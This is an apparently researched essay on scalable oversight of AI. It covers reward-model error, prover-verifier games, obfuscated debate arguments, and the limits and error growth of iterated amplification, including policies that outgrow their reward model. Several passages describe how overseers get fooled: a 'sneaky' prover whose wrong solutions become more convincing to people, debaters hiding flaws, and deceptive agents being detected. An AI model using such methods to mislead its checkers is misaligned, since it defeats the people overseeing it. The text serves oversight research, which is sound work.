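Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, compared the same scorer with and without written reasoning. The scorer, Qwen3-14B, estimated how close an agent was to its goal in text-based tasks. They measured error by

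D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the estimated and true progress. D is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for no correlation. Reasoning reduced the average error from 0.395 to 0.370 on household tasks, from 0.403 to 0.356 on shopping, and from 0.542 to 0.371 on simulated science experiments. The last change is roughly equivalent to raising the correlation from 0.41 to 0.72. The science tasks require several steps of causal reasoning, which may be why reasoning helped most there.

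Training often mattered more than reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on all five task domains and scoring in a single pass, had errors of 0.178, 0.285 and 0.283 on the same three, doing better on each than Qwen3-14B, which is about ten times its size. But single-pass models trained on one domain did badly on others. One trained only on shopping had an error of 0.707 on household tasks, no better than having no information about progress.

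The model trained on all domains was much less accurate on BlocksWorld, where an agent moves blocks into a required arrangement. Its error there was 0.489, slightly higher than the 0.466 of Qwen3-14B without reasoning or special training. Estimating progress in BlocksWorld can require working out how many moves remain, and finding a shortest plan is NP-hard in general. A computational limit could explain this result, but so could differences in the training data. Varying the number of blocks could help distinguish between these explanations.

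Standard benchmarks for reward models may measure difficulty that doesn't come from a lack of computation. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) tested single-pass reward models on RM-Bench, where a model must pick the better of two responses. A standard model built on Qwen3-8B chose correctly on 93.1% of easy pairs, 73.9% of normal ones and 34.8% of hard ones, where guessing gives 50%. A lack of computation should push accuracy toward 50%, not far below it. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the worse response has the more attractive style, so these models were preferring style to substance. *AdaJudge*'s method of combining information from across the response raised accuracy on hard pairs to 43.0%, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model reached 50.0%.

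A conventional program can also do part of the judge's work. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a language model extracts simple facts from a record of an agent's behavior, and an automated logic solver combines them into a verdict. Judges with as few as 7 billion parameters stayed above 90% accuracy at detecting deception by agents with up to 72 billion, while ordinary language-model judges became less accurate as the agents grew. The solver does computation that the small network doesn't have to, but the verdict still depends on the network extracting the right facts.

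### Solutions that a small verifier can check

A developer can also train the stronger model to make its solutions easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this for grade-school mathematics with a *prover-verifier game*. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that a small verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. They then retrained the verifier on solutions from both provers and repeated the process.

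Over successive rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, which had become clearer, but worse at checking the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, which had become more convincing.

The verifier could see the whole problem, so it lacked skill rather than information. A clear solution also reduces the computation it needs, because checking written steps is easier than finding them. This works for grade-school problems, whose solutions are short, but the verdict of a full debate or amplification tree may have no short proof. The method also needs known answers to tell the helpful prover's successes from the sneaky prover's.

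Kenton and colleagues tried to make solutions clearer by prompting their policy to write them in short numbered steps, with a fixed judge and no critic. This was not enough, as accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary setup and then fell faster. They suggest that the format took up capacity the policy needed for mathematics.

### The power to detect obfuscated arguments

In the 2025 discussion of a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Geoffrey Irving remarked that most oversight experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Beth Barnes replied that she would like experiments to use well-informed, well-trained human judges and test whether they reach the right answer very reliably. She argued that aiming only for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline requires many examples, which then have to be cheap and shallow.

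A perfect score on a small test set would not establish that a judge is highly reliable. The ARC-AGI-2 set that Elasky and colleagues used has 120 puzzles, and a judge with a true error rate of 2.5% would have about a 5% chance of getting them all right. If the questions gave debaters no opportunity to hide a flaw, a perfect score on even a much larger set would not be evidence about obfuscation.

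Elasky and colleagues say the concern about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their protocol. But most of their critics' errors were endorsements of wrong answers, so some flaws escaped both the proposer and the critic. The experiment involved no training, so it can't show whether a model trained to win would learn to produce such flaws on purpose.

In the discussion with Irving and Barnes, Jacob Pfau proposed a dataset of questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. This would test how often honest debaters can find stable arguments, though the judge would again lack a document that the debaters can see.

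## Whether bounded models cap what iterated amplification can reach

Developers who use iterated amplification train a model on a human's assisted answers, then let that model assist in the next round. A small model can't learn to answer arbitrarily hard questions this way, however many rounds they run, because each round ends by compressing the human's assisted answers into a network no larger than the last one.

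### A ceiling that more rounds can't raise

Let M(t) be the model after t rounds. Iterated amplification is the loop

M(t+1) = Distill(Amplify(M(t))).

Amplify forms a team of one human and k calls to the model, and Distill trains a network on the team's answers. The network can learn either to answer questions or, as a reward model, to score answers the way the team would.

Let a model's size be the number of operations it performs for one answer, including any reasoning it writes out. Parameter count alone wouldn't limit what a model can compute, because a fixed set of weights with no limit on its written steps can carry out any computation. Let F(s) be the set of functions that networks of size at most s can compute. Distill produces every M(t) for t ≥ 1, so if it only produces networks of size at most s, each of these models is in F(s). If HCH's answers form a function outside F(s), each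 of these models disagrees with HCH on at least one question, however many rounds the developers run.

Developers can also amplify once more when they use the model. If the human's part of the work costs h, the team costs at most ks + h. With j levels of calls, it costs at most

kʲ·s + (1 + k + … + kʲ⁻¹)·h.

With ten calls per team, one extra level takes 10 calls to the model and three take 1,000. If s is polynomial in the length n of the question, the total stays polynomial when the number of extra levels is fixed or proportional to log n. For example, with four calls per team, log₂ n levels take 4^(log₂ n) = n² calls. The total becomes super-polynomial only if the number of levels grows faster than log n.

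Suppose the only way to count the primes in a range were to test each number, and the model had time for 2²⁰ tests, or about a million. The human tests single numbers and adds two counts together. Each round doubles the range the model can handle, so after about 20 rounds it can count the primes in a range of a million numbers. The human and the model together can then handle a range of two million, but the next model trained to imitate them doesn't have time to, so further rounds add nothing. Real counting methods are faster, so the limit is higher in practice, but it still exists.

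The ceiling limits only the best case. F(s) may contain functions that answer far better than any human, and amplification may be the only way to get the labels needed to find them. The loop can also stall well below the ceiling if distillation loses as much in each round as amplification gains.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five artificial tasks. In each, the model X receives some data, such as a permutation or a graph, and answers questions about it. A hand-coded program stood in for the human. It could ask X subquestions, and it always got correct answers to basic questions about the data, such as where the permutation sends one item. Task size grew from 8 to 64 during training.

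| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Queries to the program | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after k applications? | Apply half the number, twice | 7,000 | In L |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier ones? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition | 6,000 | P-complete |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree containing this vertex? | Find a vertex on the way to the label and ask about that | 20,000 | In L |
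| Shortest path | How far is it from one vertex to another? | Find the first step and ask about the rest | 24,000 | NL-complete |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs matching a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 | In TC⁰ |

The last column follows from standard results, not from the paper. NL is the class of problems that a machine with logarithmic memory can solve if it is allowed to guess. All five tasks are in P, so none needs a tree with more than polynomially many different questions.

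Some trees can still be huge if we count repeated questions. In expression evaluation with 64 variables, the first eight have known values. If each later variable depends on the two before it, the tree for the last variable has about 590 billion leaves but only 58 different questions about variables. HCH would answer each repetition separately, while amplification only needs X to learn the 58 answers. The experiments also used random definitions, for which the tree for the last variable has only about 14 leaves on average.

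The shortest path task doesn't produce a finite tree of subquestions, because the program finds the first step from x to y by querying X with that same question. It sometimes also tries a random neighbour of x as an alternative, and uses X's distance estimates to choose between the two. An ordinary recursive program that worked this way would never finish. The method works in training because the program improves on X's current answer, and X then learns the improved answer.

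X was a transformer with six layers for processing the data and three more for the questions. Christiano and colleagues made the tasks larger whenever X predicted at least 85% of the team's answers correctly. To keep training stable, they had the team consult a copy of X whose weights were averaged over recent training, instead of the latest version.

X learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with supervised learning from correct answers. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question because the team had to generate each answer. However, it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the program, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is a large advantage if correct answers are hard to obtain or unavailable, though the program's way of splitting questions was very easy to learn.

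Accuracy dropped twice with each level of depth. The team was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than X was on questions one level shallower, because it had to combine several answers from X that all needed to be correct. X was then always less accurate than the team it was learning from.

These experiments don't test whether bounded models limit what amplification can reach, because supervised learning reached high accuracy on the same tasks, so a network that size could already learn them. Expression evaluation is P-complete, so a transformer that answers in one pass would eventually fail on some larger programs unless P equals TC⁰, but random programs with 64 variables are far easier than that. The experiments do show that the loop can be stable without any correct answers to the full questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether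 people can split up real questions usefully.

### How errors build up with depth

Suppose that distillation makes the student disagree with its team on a share ε of questions, and that the human splits each question into k subquestions. Let e(d) be the share of questions at depth d that the model gets wrong. If the human always combines correct subanswers correctly, then

e(d+1) ≤ ε + k·e(d).

With ε = 1% and k = 4, the bound is 1% for questions the human answers alone, then 5%, 21% and 85% for the next three levels, and it exceeds 100% at the level after that. The bound at depth d is ε(kᵈ − 1)/(k − 1), so guaranteeing an error below 5% at depth ten would require a distillation error of about one in seven million.

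The bound is pessimistic because it adds the errors. If the errors are independent and every subanswer matters, the same four levels have error rates of 1%, 4.9%, 19% and 57%. A human who notices that two subanswers conflict can lower these rates further. But the bound also assumes that the subquestions people ask are no harder for the model than others at the same depth. When the human tested for primes by asking about ranges of possible factors, X was right on 99.95% of the subquestions, but the conclusion was wrong half the time.

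The human could also ask each subquestion three times and take the majority answer. If the three errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³, which is about 0.03% when e is 1%. The bound then becomes

e(d+1) ≤ ε + k(3e(d)² − 2e(d)³).

The error bound now runs 1%, 1.12%, 1.15% and settles near 1.2%, but each question takes 12 calls instead of four. If the distillation error ε exceeds about 2.1%, the bound keeps growing with depth instead of settling.

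Copies of one model don't err independently. If they answer deterministically, all three give the same answer and the vote changes nothing. Random sampling makes the copies differ, but they still share whatever the network has learned wrongly. With ε = 1% and four subquestions, the bound settles near 1.6% if 5% of errors affect all three copies at once and the rest are independent, but it doesn't settle if 10% are shared. Voting can therefore control errors at great depth only if shared errors are rare.

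### Later tests on language models

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, ran a similar loop without a human. They trained a 14-million-parameter transformer on correct answers to short problems. It then answered slightly longer problems, trained on its own answers, and repeated the process. Nobody split up the questions, so progress depended on the model solving problems a little harder than those it had trained on.

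This worked well on some tasks. For addition with the digits written in reverse order, the model started with correct answers for up to 16 digits and reached nearly perfect accuracy at 100. With digits in the usual order, the model collapsed within ten rounds, a kind of failure Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". Many wrong answers were too short, and discarding unusually short answers was enough to keep accuracy above 98% for up to 70 digits.

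Multiplication needed voting as well. The researchers trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models' answers were right 31% of the time on average, while those that passed the vote were right 93.3% of the time. Combining the vote with the length filter gave nearly perfect accuracy on products of two nine-digit numbers after 31 rounds. With neither filter, accuracy on two six-digit numbers was only 13.7% after seven rounds.

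The vote corrects errors less well than these figures suggest, because the 93.3% leaves out every question on which the models disagreed, and a human who needs all four subanswers can't discard the difficult ones. The other 6.7% of agreed answers were wrong. Independent mistakes in a long calculation would almost never produce the same wrong result, so even separately trained models shared some errors.

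Lee and colleagues also added wrong labels on purpose. Training still worked up to a threshold of wrong labels and then collapsed, much as the voting bound does when distillation error is too high. The threshold was higher after 20 rounds than after five. Dropping or slightly changing digits, as the model itself tended to do, did more damage than replacing answers with random numbers. Distillation can apparently smooth over errors with no pattern, an effect the bound leaves out, but it passes on systematic errors. The model's accuracy on questions it had labelled wrongly fell as training continued.

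These experiments fixed the number of parameters, but not the computation per answer. The model runs once for every digit or step it writes, so longer problems got more computation. The results therefore aren't evidence that repeated distillation can get around the ceiling. They suggest that larger models help, since pretrained models with one and three billion parameters extended their addition skills faster than the small one, and the larger of the two did better. Some of their advantage over the small model may come from pretraining rather than size.

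Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, which the company says it trained by iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification here means spending more computation on an answer, with techniques like written reasoning, checking and sampling several responses. The model then learns to produce the improved answer more directly. The size of the network limits this method, even if the company is right that an overseer's intelligence doesn't. The company also chose not to train for very long reasoning, partly because shorter reasoning is easier to distill.

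Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to models with up to 671 billion parameters. By the company's own measurements, the largest matched DeepSeek R1, a leading open reasoning model at the time, with 60% shorter reasoning. Distillation may therefore have saved a good deal of computation, but it didn't make written reasoning unnecessary, and the company still offers a separate reasoning mode. Neither announcement gives results for each round, so it's unclear whether the gains were levelling off. Neither describes a human splitting up questions, so these models are weak evidence about amplification as Christiano and colleagues proposed it.

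### The dispute about equilibrium policies

Hubinger's 2020 post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, assumes that training and the resulting models are arbitrarily strong. A limit on model size contradicts that assumption. A commenter on the post objects on this basis that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P. At equilibrium, where every model has the best possible training score, the proposals in the post would solve such problems, so safety arguments about their equilibrium policies wouldn't cover any system anyone actually trained.

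The commenter pointed out that this assumes P doesn't contain PSPACE. For amplification, Hubinger's follow-up makes the assumption unnecessary, because weak HCH reaches EXP, which is provably larger than P. Another reader objected that an ordinary computer can solve problems outside P given enough time. The commenter replied that he meant what machines can do in practice.

The proofs also puzzled him, because they treat each call to the model as a single step for the human. A real model takes time to answer. If it always answered in polynomial time, it couldn't solve problems outside P, and the equilibrium in the proofs couldn't exist.

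Rohin Shah replied that the polynomial-time human is an analogy for a real person with limited abilities. Applied to real people, the commenter's premise would be that nobody can build a machine that solves problems humans can't, which he considered much less plausible. He agreed that trained models won't be optimal, but thought it was still useful to know what would happen if they were. He compared this to reinforcement learning, where he trusts a practical algorithm more if it is based on one proven to converge under ideal conditions. Shah found Hubinger's proofs less convincing than the original debate proof, because they have the human simulate a Turing machine. In the debate proof, the players narrow down a disagreement, which is also how debate is supposed to work in practice.

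Hubinger accepted that arguments about equilibrium policies may not apply to real models. He didn't think this was necessarily bad for the proposals, and said researchers therefore need to find guarantees that hold away from equilibrium.

Shah's comparison is only partly reassuring. When an algorithm has a convergence proof, developers can usually get closer to the optimum with more data and computation. But if HCH's answer takes exponentially more computation than the model has, even the largest practical increase may not bring the model much closer. Besides being less accurate than HCH, a bounded model may lack an ability that the human's way of splitting questions relies on, as X did when it couldn't find factors. An argument that HCH is honest and careful therefore doesn't show that a bounded model trained toward HCH gives reliable answers.

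Hubinger's demand for guarantees that hold away from equilibrium seems right, but few exist. The bound on accumulated errors is one, since it applies to imperfect models. Without voting, however, it is useful for only a few levels. The theorem for prover-estimator debate also allows for debaters with limited computation, but it requires honest arguments to be stable.

### What alignment costs at a fixed size

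Every training method has a ceiling, not just amplification. A network of size s trained without regard to alignment, on whatever measure of success is available, is also in F(s), so it can't match HCH on hard questions either. Amplification is competitive if it produces a model about as capable as an unaligned one of the same size, even if both fall far short of HCH. Christiano hoped amplification would match the capabilities of known unaligned methods and didn't claim it would exceed them.

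This is a good reply to the claim that the ceiling alone makes amplification pointless, but it doesn't show that the penalty for alignment is small. The 2018 experiments suggest a small penalty, though they used a program that split the tasks perfectly. Two other penalties could be larger in practice.

The model X has to answer subquestions as well as the questions that users care about. Christiano and colleagues note that the mix of training questions must cover both and determines how the model allocates its capacity. An unaligned model can use all its capacity on the questions that users care about. How much this difference matters depends on whether the subquestions require skills that the model needs anyway.

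Some abilities may also be hard to break into smaller questions. A good translator relies on a feel for whole sentences that she can't fully explain, and a team whose members each see only a few words might never reproduce it. A network trained directly on translations can learn it without an explanation. An aligned model of the same size would then perform worse for reasons unrelated to the ceiling.

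### Policies larger than their reward model

The competitiveness reply compares two models of the same size, but a reward model is often smaller than the policy it scores. When it is, an unaligned policy of size p has a higher ceiling than the reward model of size s and may give answers the reward model can't check.

In the simple version of prime counting, suppose the reward model has time for 2²⁰ primality tests and the policy has time for 2²⁶. The policy can count the primes in a range of 67 million numbers, but it could also report a count that is off by one, and the reward model couldn't detect the error in one call. A human could check the count by splitting the range into 64 parts and calling the reward model on each, but this takes as many tests as the policy used. If the developers distilled those 64 calls into another network of size s, that network would again be unable to check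 the count.

When checking an answer is as hard as finding it, a reward model of size s needs about p/s calls to oversee a policy of size p, which takes about p computation in total. This roughly doubles the computation for each answer, which may be acceptable, but it removes the main reason for having a small reward model. When answers come with short proofs, like the factors of a composite number, a much smaller reward model is enough. The competitiveness reply therefore works for a reward model only when developers let it use about as much computation as the policy, or when answers are much easier to check than to find.

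### Growing the model between rounds

Developers could also make the model larger in every round. A network of size k·s + h can reproduce the team exactly by running the old model k times and doing the human's part itself, so distillation doesn't have to lose anything. The calls don't require more parameters, because they all use the same weights. But with four calls per team, the model needs about a million times as many operations after ten rounds, which is about as much computation as running the whole tree.

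Slower growth helps if the student can find shortcuts. If the model doubles in size each round while the team makes four calls, ten rounds increase the computation about a thousandfold, but each student has to do the team's work with about half the computation the team uses. In the simple version of prime counting, the team makes only two calls, so doubling the model is enough without shortcuts, and each round doubles the length of the range. Counting the primes below 2⁶⁴ this way would still take 2⁶⁴ tests. Growing the model keeps its size polynomial for trees whose depth is proportional to log n, but not for trees of polynomial depth unless the student finds a shortcut at nearly every level.

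Growth can also make oversight harder, because the team from one round has to train a larger model in the next. If the new model's size is at most k·s + h, the team uses at least as much computation per answer as the new model, though that doesn't guarantee good oversight. If developers instead make the new model a hundred times larger than the old one while the team still makes ten calls, the new model can use about ten times as much computation per answer as the team that is supposed to correct it.
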